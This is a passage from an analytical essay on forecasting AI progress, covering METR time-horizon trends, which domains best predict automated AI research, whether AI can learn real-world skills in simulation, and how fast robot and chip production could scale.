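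Later work suggests that the benchmark trend itself is solid. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

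OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how well agents do on real tasks from the company's own researchers. The agents did worse on these than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly misleading. One such forecast put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

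Naam compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, which widens the gap. Some real requests are vague or impossible, so agents fail at them however short they are, and these failures lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If OpenAI's agents complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks lasting about three hours, fitting a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR measured for the best public models. This estimate is rough because the models and the rules for counting success differ.

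A constant twelvefold gap would delay a forecast by only 13 months at the current software rate, and a constant 33-fold gap by 18 months. A widening gap would matter much more, and Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short period, and researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, says that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Harder tasks could hold down the measured horizon, just as harder roads could hold down Tesla's.

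### Comparing the domains by their features

A more careful way to choose a precedent is to ask what made progress fast or slow in each domain, then check which of those conditions hold in AI research.

| Domain | Can a computer check success? | Cost of a failure | Speed and cost of a trial | Available data | Can people cover the gaps? | Who must approve use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Partly: it can count crashes and takeovers | Injury or death | Real time, with a car on the road | Many miles, few serious crashes | Yes, from the driver's seat or remotely, at a cost | Regulators |
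| Robot manipulation | Sometimes; often a person must judge | Usually a broken object | Real time, with a robot and someone to reset the scene | Little | Yes, by remote control or by hand | Mostly the owner of the site |
| Go | Yes | A lost game | Well under a second on average in large-scale self-play | Unlimited through self-play | Not during a match | Nobody |
| Competition mathematics | Yes, for numerical answers and formal proofs | A wrong answer | Minutes, cheap | Many past problems | Not during a contest | Nobody |
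| Software engineering | Mostly, through tests | From nothing to a serious data breach | Minutes to hours, usually cheap | Abundant code | Yes, by reviewing the code | The employer or customer |
| AI research | Partly: scores yes, importance no | Usually wasted compute and time | Minutes to months, from cheap to very expensive | Abundant code, few records of judgment | Yes, and researchers already do | Mostly the laboratory itself |

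AI research looks most like software engineering. Failures rarely hurt anyone, people can review the work, and a laboratory can adopt its own tools without asking a regulator. It differs mainly in the work that is slowest and hardest to measure, where an experiment may need thousands of chips or it may take years to learn whether an idea was good.

METR's growth rates fit the table reasonably well, since mathematics and programming improved quickly and driving improved slowly. But we can't tell from the fit which feature matters most, because a trial that needs only computing time is usually also cheap, harmless and unregulated. Favorable conditions also don't guarantee fast progress, since Go programs had them and still improved slowly for decades.

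The evidence is mixed on whether driving has improved slowly because it requires high reliability. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons on its own tasks grow at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. A stricter reliability requirement may therefore delay when a system becomes useful without slowing its improvement.

### Four kinds of research work

A single precedent can't cover the whole of AI research, because a researcher's week mixes tasks that have little in common.

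The coding and optimization in AI research are software engineering, so they need no precedent from another domain. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was well defined and scored by running time, so it represents the easier end of this work. According to Udinmwen, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The best guide is therefore AI's progress in software engineering as companies practice it, which may be slower than its progress in programming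 contests.

Small experiments are closer to Go. An agent can change one part of a model, train it briefly, check the score and try again. A laboratory with 10,000 chips could run 240,000 experiments a day if each used one chip for an hour. At that rate, it would take about 20 days to match the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. But the goal is the same in every game of Go, while an experiment is worth running only if someone has chosen a sensible question. A method that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one.

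Large training runs share driving's main difficulty, which is that realistic trials are slow and expensive. To show with 95% confidence that an agent ruins fewer than one run in 100, a laboratory would need about 300 runs without a failure, which would take 30 years at ten large runs a year. No company will wait that long, so companies will have to rely on smaller rehearsals and human supervision. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Supervision is easier than in a car, because engineers can often stop a run and restart from a saved copy, and errors waste money rather than kill people. Driving therefore predicts that people will stay in charge of large runs for some time, but not that these runs will need decades of testing.

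How much this slows research depends on how often progress requires a large run. METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic, which Davidson counts as some evidence against the view that much progress depends on methods that appear only at larger scales.

Choosing what to study has the weakest precedents. Robot manipulation is similar in that it also lacks records of what skilled people do and often needs a person to judge the result. Go may be a better comparison, because programs couldn't reliably judge an unfinished game until Monte Carlo tree search let them play it out many times. A laboratory can repeatedly test an idea when each test takes an hour, but it can't run a two-year research program thousands of times. If this comparison is right, progress on long-term judgment will depend on finding a faster way to predict how a project will turn out.

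The little evidence available suggests improvement from a low level. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. Two ratings are too few to estimate a rate of improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish for work that is difficult to check.

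### Choosing a precedent after the fact

People can pick the domain that supports what they already believe, such as Go if they expect an intelligence explosion or driving if they doubt it. Comparing domains in a table of features makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because anyone who draws up the table in 2026 already knows which domains were slow. They could make driving the closest match by adding a column for how often rare situations arise, or favor Go by adding one for whether the work happens on a computer.

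Erdil thinks that extending a trend is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but that for tasks it can't yet do, forecasters should reason from how hard the task is and what data and computing power it needs. By this rule, coding and most small experiments don't require precedents. They have records of their own, which are better evidence about AI research than a trend in cars, so the choice of precedent matters mainly for judgment.

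Erdil's examples also show how feature lists can mislead. In an influential 2013 paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would do relatively well at problems with measurable criteria for success, because a programmer had to write rules for every contingency. Within a decade, language models were writing essays and answering questions without anyone supplying such rules. A large supply of text had made up for the lack of a clear score. Measurable success matters again today because it lets developers train models by trial and error. A new training method could again make that column of the table less important.

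Both sides could avoid the problem by committing to predictions now. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after METR's November update. If the software rate continues, public models will by then have a time horizon of nearly 600 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At driving's rate, the horizon will be only 47 hours. Companies' internal records would provide a harder test. An agent's horizon on real research should double in about four months if METR's software trend carries over, but grow by only 15% if it follows Tesla's. These predictions are far enough apart that even noisy data could distinguish them after a year or two, provided companies keep the mix of tasks constant.

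### The last skill to be automated

METR expects the date and speed of full automation to depend on whichever skills AI masters last, so an average across skills can be badly misleading. Suppose research needs two skills, and AI must handle month-long tasks, about 160 hours, in both. In the first skill, AI can handle 27-hour tasks, and that horizon doubles every 3.6months, so it reaches 160 hours in nine months. In the second, the horizon is only half an hour. Reaching 160 hours would take 2.8 years if the horizon doubled every four months, as it might for a lagging skill like computer use, and almost 14 years if it doubled every 20 months.

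The growth rate of the lagging skill matters more than its starting point. A slow-growing skill that started with a horizon of three hours instead of half an hour would still take more than nine years. Forecasters need to know whether research judgment will catch up, as computer use seemed to be doing, or improve at roughly the rate of Tesla's software. METR had too few domains with short horizons to say which is more common.

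A laboratory could do without people only once the last skill is automated, but research can speed up a good deal before then. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticized the company's argument for overlooking this possibility. People can fill in where agents fall short. In OpenAI's records, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Those tasks were not fully automated, but the agents may still have saved the researchers most of a day's work.

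How far this arrangement can go depends on whether cheap trials can replace good judgment. A commenter on Kwa's post about research speed-ups wrote that in product development, faster coding lets a team test more ideas for less money, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. AI laboratories may do better where an experiment returns a clear score. Otherwise, researchers will have more results to read and no faster way to decide which ones matter.

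## Whether AI can learn real-world work from inside a data center

If AI mastered the last of these skills and a laboratory no longer needed human researchers, the resulting system would be excellent at AI research but might still be a novice at running a clinic or settling a lawsuit. Some skeptics now accept that AI may soon do AI research, but expect it to be good only at what it can practice inside a laboratory.

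### Reed's argument

Reed makes a detailed case for this view in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He supposes that companies do automate AI research, then argues in five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and AI is no exception.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most tasks no usable examples exist.
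4. Simulations and machine-made data won't help either.
5. So AI will become broadly competent only as people put it to work throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school under pressure to improve its exam results can drill its pupils on past papers, and they may learn little else. An AI that improves itself in isolation can aim only at its own tests, so its scores could rise while its ability outside the laboratory stayed the same. Reed's example is SWE-bench, a test in which models try to fix problems in real software projects. He reports that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

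That gap alone doesn't prove his point. If maintainers always rejected half of what the graders accepted, doubling the score would still double the number of useful fixes. Goodhart's law becomes a problem when training widens the gap by raising the score in ways that maintainers don't value. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives a medical example of how large a gap can be. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

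As evidence that AI needs practice, Reed cites how companies train it now. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI models, says each one takes one engineer a week and corrects one failure. Reed argues that this piecemeal work would be unnecessary if skills transferred well. But the labor wouldn't delay an automated laboratory for long. Ten thousand such environments would take one engineer about 200 years, but an AI workforce equal to 200,000 people could in principle build them in an afternoon. The workforce would still need to know what good performance looks like in jobs it had never done, which is Reed's first reason for doubting simulation.

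His second reason is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't produce the answer. This argument is convincing for launching a product or running for office, but much less so for bookkeeping or translation, where people can say in advance what good work is. Reed's fourth step therefore covers fewer jobs than his conclusion does.

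The third step is also too strong. Reed compares training a model on writing about jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. But many jobs leave some record of the work itself, such as contracts, court filings and emails. Those records may be private or incomplete, but a model that learned more from each example could get more out of them. Reed exempts coding and some legal, marketing and communications work, which models can practice by working for the AI company itself.

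### Patel's broadly deployed explosion

Patel also thinks that AI must learn from experience, but he expects the consequences to be more dramatic. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that the main weakness of current models is that they don't improve with use as employees do. A model helping him write an essay may grasp his preferences after a few paragraphs but loses them when the session ends. Having the model leave notes for its next session doesn't solve the problem. Patel compares this approach to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one attempt and giving the next pupil written instructions.

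Models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after their main training ends. If developers achieve it, copies of a model could learn different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it might happen without further improvement in algorithms. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as well as people do.

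Pooling experience across many copies of an AI could greatly speed up learning. Suppose a tricky situation comes up once in every 1,000 jobs. A person who does ten jobs a day would need more than a year of work to be 95% sure of meeting it, while a thousand copies working at the same pace would almost certainly meet it on the first day. But Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns, since the millionth copy of an AI consultant would seldom see anything important that the others had missed. He also expects continual learning to arrive gradually, taking another five to ten years to reach human level.

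Patel and Narayanan both expect AI to learn much of its work through deployment, but they disagree about how long deployment will take. Narayanan thinks organizations need decades to adapt. Patel thinks companies use AI so little mainly because it lacks the abilities they need. He thinks a model that learned like a good employee would be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that already worked well.

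### The test Cotra and Narayanan discussed

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, Cotra suggested that AI companies might develop a very general, fast-learning system almost entirely through simulated settings and their own internal use. Training on games and code could then transfer to other work. As an illustration, she said ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples needed to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to 10,000. On her view, AI would still need some real-world experience, but perhaps little enough for one firm to supply, since 100 lawyers who each completed 100 pieces of work a year would produce 10,000 examples in that time.

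Narayanan expected AI to learn how to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks in real organizations. He added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the supply of data. He thought AI research assistants were already more useful than shopping agents partly because a poor report wastes some time, whereas a mistaken purchase spends somebody's money.

They also disagreed about reliability. Narayanan emphasized the gap between what AI can do at its best and what it does dependably. Cotra suspected that the gap came from one or two missing skills, such as noticing and correcting one's own errors or learning from few examples. If so, developers might not have to collect data on every rare failure, because an agent with those skills could handle many failures itself. Narayanan agreed this was possible but thought slow progress was more likely.

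Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be "any real-world capability" that a company had developed entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that was too slow and expensive to sell would still count, because he expected costs to fall.

### Driving learned in simulation

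Driving has come closest to meeting this test. In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a driving system without having it imitate human drivers. Most of them work at Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company. They began with a simulator that shows cars as simple shapes on real street maps. One program controlled every car, so the surrounding traffic became more skillful as the program improved. The program earned rewards for behavior such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, driving smoothly and obeying traffic rules. In 96 hours on 16 chips, it drove 2.4 billion kilometers, about five times as far as Waymo's cars have driven on real roads with nobody at the wheel.

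The researchers then froze this program and trained a vision system to extract the information it needed from camera images. They used 1.83 million real images from about 51 hours of driving, each paired with a description of the scene. They also trained another system, with the same images and computing power, to copy what the human drivers had done. They tested both on photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. The system that had taught itself to drive scored 0.574 out of 1, and the one trained to copy human drivers scored 0.206.

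This is good evidence that simulation can supply practice for driving, but it doesn't meet Narayanan's test, because Xiong and colleagues tested the system on benchmarks rather than roads. The simplified simulator also leaves out brake lights and hand signals, which they think a car could still learn by imitating people. Their best version trained on another 300,000 images generated from the test scenes, which raised the score on the same streets to 0.636.

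The benchmark also illustrates Goodhart's law. In some of its most extreme scenarios, other cars hit the test car whatever it does. A program that just accelerates straight ahead scored 0.227 at this level, while the trained system scored 0.162 because it waited for oncoming cars. A laboratory that trained for the higher score would produce a worse driver. Xiong and colleagues noticed this because they already knew what good driving looks like, but automated researchers might not know what good work looks like in an unfamiliar job.

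*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports similar work. Its camera-based system scored 95.3 on a test of four-second driving plans, and recorded human drivers scored 94.8. Because the plans are so short, the result doesn't show that the system drives better than people. Recorded driving supplied the scenes and destinations for training, but not the behavior. For real-world deployment, Xiaomi trains the policy among other cars that the policy also controls, because replayed or rule-based traffic doesn't respond to a car as real drivers do.

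A few systems trained in simulation have driven real vehicles. The driving policy in *MILER* (2026) trained for about 68 hours on one chip, then drove two vehicles around a three-kilometer test track with hairpin bends, obstacles and stretches of tall grass. Each vehicle completed three laps without human intervention, although the simulator had used the dimensions of only one of them. But those 18 kilometers are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the system needs help less than once every six kilometers on average, and a driverless taxi must go much farther than that without help.

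*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a case where simulation alone wasn't enough. The researchers combined simulated driving with 11 minutes of data from a full-size race car. The car then succeeded in 37.5% of its test runs on an oval track, and it failed less often as they added more real driving.

Such trials are still unusual. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the overwhelming majority of studies that train cars by trial and error were run only in simulation. In April 2026, *Sim2Real-AD* still described examples of full-size vehicles driven by foundation models without further real-world training as very limited.

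A car that learned to drive entirely in simulation would still need millions of real miles to show that it was safe, because its simulated crash rate is only as trustworthy as the simulator. Simulation could therefore shorten training far more than the testing needed to justify removing the driver.

### Weddings, games and reliability

AI has made less progress on Narayanan's other examples. In August 2026, Cotra scored her forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She was confident that no AI had yet organized a typical wedding for 100 guests by itself, since someone would have publicized it. She expected poor reliability and judgment to be serious obstacles. She was less sure whether an AI had organized a child's birthday party, because every component seemed to exist, but she found no documented case.

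AI has shown more transfer in games. Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI would play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or much help from software. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game after months of play, and in June Fable finished another in about 50 hours. But guides to Pokémon are all over the internet, so finishing these games isn't a clean test of learning something new. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents with software tailored to the game won six of ten attempts at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting. Cotra thinks a top player would do much better after 50 hours of practice.

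Companies don't disclose everything in their training data, so it is hard to prove that a model has learned a skill without training for it. Claude's success at programming a robot dog is helpful evidence, since Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to train Claude for robotics. But that work was mostly software, which Claude had practiced extensively. Whole jobs are a harder test. Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that, according to the AI researcher François Chollet, AI still can't do any job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision, not even translation or customer support.

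Narayanan presented newer evidence on reliability in a July 2026 keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* His group measured whether agents gave consistent results, handled small changes, detected their own failures, and avoided irreversible damage. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

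Consistency matters a lot in practice. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks, but if it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, someone must check everything. Narayanan's results are evidence against the idea that reliability improves automatically as models become more capable. They don't rule out Cotra's explanation, because models may still lack the skill of noticing their own errors.

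### How quickly a good learner could catch up

The best reply to Reed is that a system that learns quickly on the job needs little practice beforehand. People often learn this way. Patel points out that they can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training. The hardware is therefore good enough for a lot of useful work, but the robots lack a human-like ability to learn. If an automated laboratory found a learning method this good, a robot would not need to practice in a thousand homes to learn to fold laundry.

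Reed doubts that a sealed laboratory could find such a method, because it would need a diverse set of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one, as he says evolution had. But evolution also shows that a learner can go well beyond the problems that shaped it, since people can learn to drive and keep accounts, which played no part in human evolution. A laboratory could test for this on a small scale by training a method on some games, languages and programming tools and then trying it on others. Models' rapid gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where players must discover the rules, suggest that some of this ability can improve without deployment. It is unknown whether it extends to jobs with slow or ambiguous feedback.

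Patel has a different objection. He finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability, when human researchers have failed for decades. Researchers can build a system that outperforms them, as DeepMind's researchers did for Go, so this objection isn't decisive. But finding a new learning method may depend on research judgment that AI still lacks, in which case human researchers would have to supply that judgment.

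Patel also notes that AI companies pay to train their models in specific skills, such as using spreadsheets, which he argues would be pointless if they expected the models to learn them on the job soon. But a company that needs revenue this year has good reason to teach those skills anyway, so the training is weak evidence of what it expects in three years.

Some people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated continual learning as something that didn't work yet.

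Another reply, which is partly true, is that people already use AI widely enough to supply the missing experience. But a conversation improves a model only if the company can train on it and can tell whether the advice worked. Businesses may refuse to share their records, or worry about becoming dependent on one supplier. Patel expects AI companies to respond by offering discounts to customers who share data, or by withholding their best models from those who don't. Reed adds that an AI company could run its own factories and record its workers, though this would be slow and expensive.

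If deployment becomes the main source of learning, companies will also lose more by keeping a model secret. Patel notes that Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it, and that a competitor could have spent that time learning from customers. This incentive to release models sooner makes Cotra's scenario, in which a company develops very general AI mostly out of public view, somewhat less likely.

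Running more copies of an AI can produce more examples, but it can't make each result arrive sooner. Suppose an AI needs ten rounds of trial and correction to become good at a job. That takes less than two weeks if each result arrives the next day, but five years if each project lasts six months, however many copies work in parallel. AI should therefore learn customer support from deployment much faster than it learns to run companies, unless it can learn from old records or predict results early.

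### The number of skills and the pace of change outside

Of the four claims about an explosion, this argument bears most directly on how many skills it would cover. The argument gives little reason to expect a late start or slow progress in AI research, because a laboratory can use its agents on its own research every day. A shortage of chips could still slow that research, but that is a separate objection. Reed accepts the automation of AI research for the sake of argument. Narayanan said in his keynote that a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, but he denies that this would automatically produce humanlike AI or transform the economy.

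The argument also gives reason to expect slower change in the physical world, since AI that can't do a job well won't transform the industry that depends on that job. But Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that even models that never learned on the job could transform the economy, because companies would reorganize their work around what the models do well. This could plausibly begin in software, where AI already does much of the work.

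How long an intelligence explosion would stay narrow depends on whether automated researchers can improve AI's ability to learn. If they can't, developers will have to add many skills one at a time, and Reed's account will be close to right. If they can, AI could pick up jobs with quick feedback within weeks of starting them. Even then, a new medicine could need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, Narayanan's example of a delay that computation can't remove.

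## Robots as a limit on chip production and industrial growth

Building factories, like running clinical trials, causes delays that more computing power can't remove. If better software can't sustain an intelligence explosion by itself, AI companies will need more and better chips. For AI to transform the physical world, someone will have to build factories of every kind. Robots could eventually do all of this work, but people do it now, so slow progress in robotics will delay growth only where people can't do the work fast enough.

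### Better chips and more chips

Two of Forethought's three feedback loops involve hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). Existing factories then make the improved chips. In the chip-production loop, robots build and run additional factories, mine the raw materials and transport them.

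Most of the steps in these loops don't need better robots:

| Step | What it takes | Who could do the physical work without better robots |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a better chip | Design work and laboratory experiments | Technicians |
| Making the new chip | Changes to existing factories, then many months of production | The factories' present staff |
| Building another chip factory | Construction and specialized equipment, over several years | Builders and engineers, while there are enough of them |
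| Supplying that factory | Mining, transport and electricity | Existing industries, up to their capacity |
| Adding factories faster than the workforce can grow | Machines that do all the work above | Nobody |

Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, because the work is more varied and engineers outside the AI companies pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. Many hardware experiments also have to be done physically, which makes chip research slower than software research. But technicians can run these experiments, so chip research doesn't depend on robots.

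A better chip design also takes time to have much effect. Suppose factories produce enough chips each year to increase the world's computing power by half. If a new design makes each chip twice as fast, the same factories will double the world's computing power instead. At the end of the year, the total will be 2 times its starting level rather than 1.5 times, which is only a third higher.

Forethought puts the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with the chip-technology loop added, and 90% with chip production as well. It calls these estimates very rough, and they exclude obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Taken at face value, they imply a 25% chance that acceleration would need better chips but no new factories, and only a 15% chance that it would need new factories. The estimate for chip technology is based on past hardware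 research, where each doubling of inputs produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. Forethought expects a smaller gain from AI because it would add more thinking without adding laboratories.

Chips could also improve a long way before reaching physical limits. Forethought estimates that they could become about 100 times better with current technology and a million times better with new kinds of technology. Building more of them could multiply computing power by a further 100,000 using energy captured on Earth.

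### The stages of an industrial explosion

Chip factories would be a small part of what robots could build. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of physical production into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Phones with cameras and microphones let the AI follow what each person is doing and suggest improvements. It also reorganizes factories and coordinates people on large projects.
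2. Robots replace the workers. No single robot has to build a copy of itself. Some factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce the whole set.
3. Very small machines build things, which is what Forethought means by nanotechnology. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

Forethought expects this to begin after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly than the explosion itself. A company can copy software at once, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Robot technology has also improved more slowly than AI algorithms. Forethought guesses that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for algorithms.

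The third stage is the most speculative. As evidence that machines might double in number within days or weeks, Forethought cites fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which can double in about six weeks. These examples show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but not that engineers could design a machine that does the same and can also help build a steelworks.

### How fast robots could multiply

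The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to Forethought. Using two methods, it estimates that the number of robots would at first double about every year once they could do all physical work and AI could control them as well as people control their bodies.

One method is to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using buildings and equipment worth about $5.4 trillion. If all of that added value had been new buildings and equipment, they could have duplicated their existing stock in 2.1 years. This ignores the cost of human labor, but Forethought thinks automated factories would more than make up for that by running day and night. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

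The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last for years. If the number of robots doubled every five months, companies would have to build new factories within weeks, at enormous expense. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up part of a robot's cost.

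The first method is better, and Forethought agrees. Earning $100,000 with a robot does not produce another robot unless someone has the parts and machines to make one.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, did a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to work out how fast the industries could expand together if robots and chips replaced their workers. In a much simpler example, an economy has machines worth $100 billion and produces $120 billion of goods a year. It uses $40 billion of these goods as materials and $10 billion to replace worn-out machines. The other $70 billion can go into new machines, so the stock of machines grows by 70% a year and doubles in about a year if the owners reinvest continuously.

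Binder also finds that output would double roughly every year. The doubling time stays well under two years when he includes construction delays, and is 20 months if the owners reinvest only half the output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories need extra workers. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would hardly change, because robots and chips are a small fraction of total output.

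Growth over ten years depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 3.2-fold |
| 3 years | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 1,024-fold |

Forethought's conclusions span several rows of this table. In the main text, it says that the first doublings might take about a year, but after working through the details in the appendix, it estimates "a few years". If the number of robots doubled every three years instead of every year, it would grow tenfold in a decade instead of a thousandfold.

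Growth might also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. After about 5.6 years there would be 4,096 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take about three weeks. Forethought says it has no reliable data on how robot costs fall with production, so the thousandfold figure could be too low as well as too high.

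All these estimates apply only once robots can do nearly all physical work. Binder expects that if AI could do people's cognitive work today, total economic output would still take several years to double, because there are few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them.

### How many robots companies make now

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière, who wrote Epoch AI's survey of robot skills, also studied how quickly companies could make more robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give these estimates for 2025:

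| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for annual production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of robotic arms, which contribute the most to factory work today, is growing slowest. Production of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but from almost nothing, and Denain and Rivière think that rate is probably an anomaly.

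Humanoid production has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year and forecasts over 50,000 for the full year. The firm's latest count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), puts shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months. If the forecast is right, production will have tripled in a year, doubling about every seven months.

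Other counts differ. The market research company IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes an industry report that claims more than 40,000 from China alone, presumably because the report counts more kinds of machine as humanoids.

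How buyers use the robots matters more than which count is right. Counterpoint Research says that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. DIGITIMES attributes most of the recent growth to shops, theme parks and other public places. An industrial explosion needs robots that help make robots, and a humanoid that performs at a theme park contributes to that only by earning its maker some revenue.

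### Factories, gears and hands

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, an increase of nearly 95% a year. Denain and Rivière ask how much faster production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In their scenario, demand soars at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

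Going from 200,000 to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years means doubling every 9 to 12 months. This is close to Forethought's estimate for self-reproducing robots, although Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage and staff the factories. But this rate is for annual production of one product, starting from a low base, whereas Forethought's is for all the robots in the world and the equipment that makes them.

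Denain and Rivière checked their figures against past emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Starting a new industry can take years even in an emergency. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite wartime urgency and plenty of government money.

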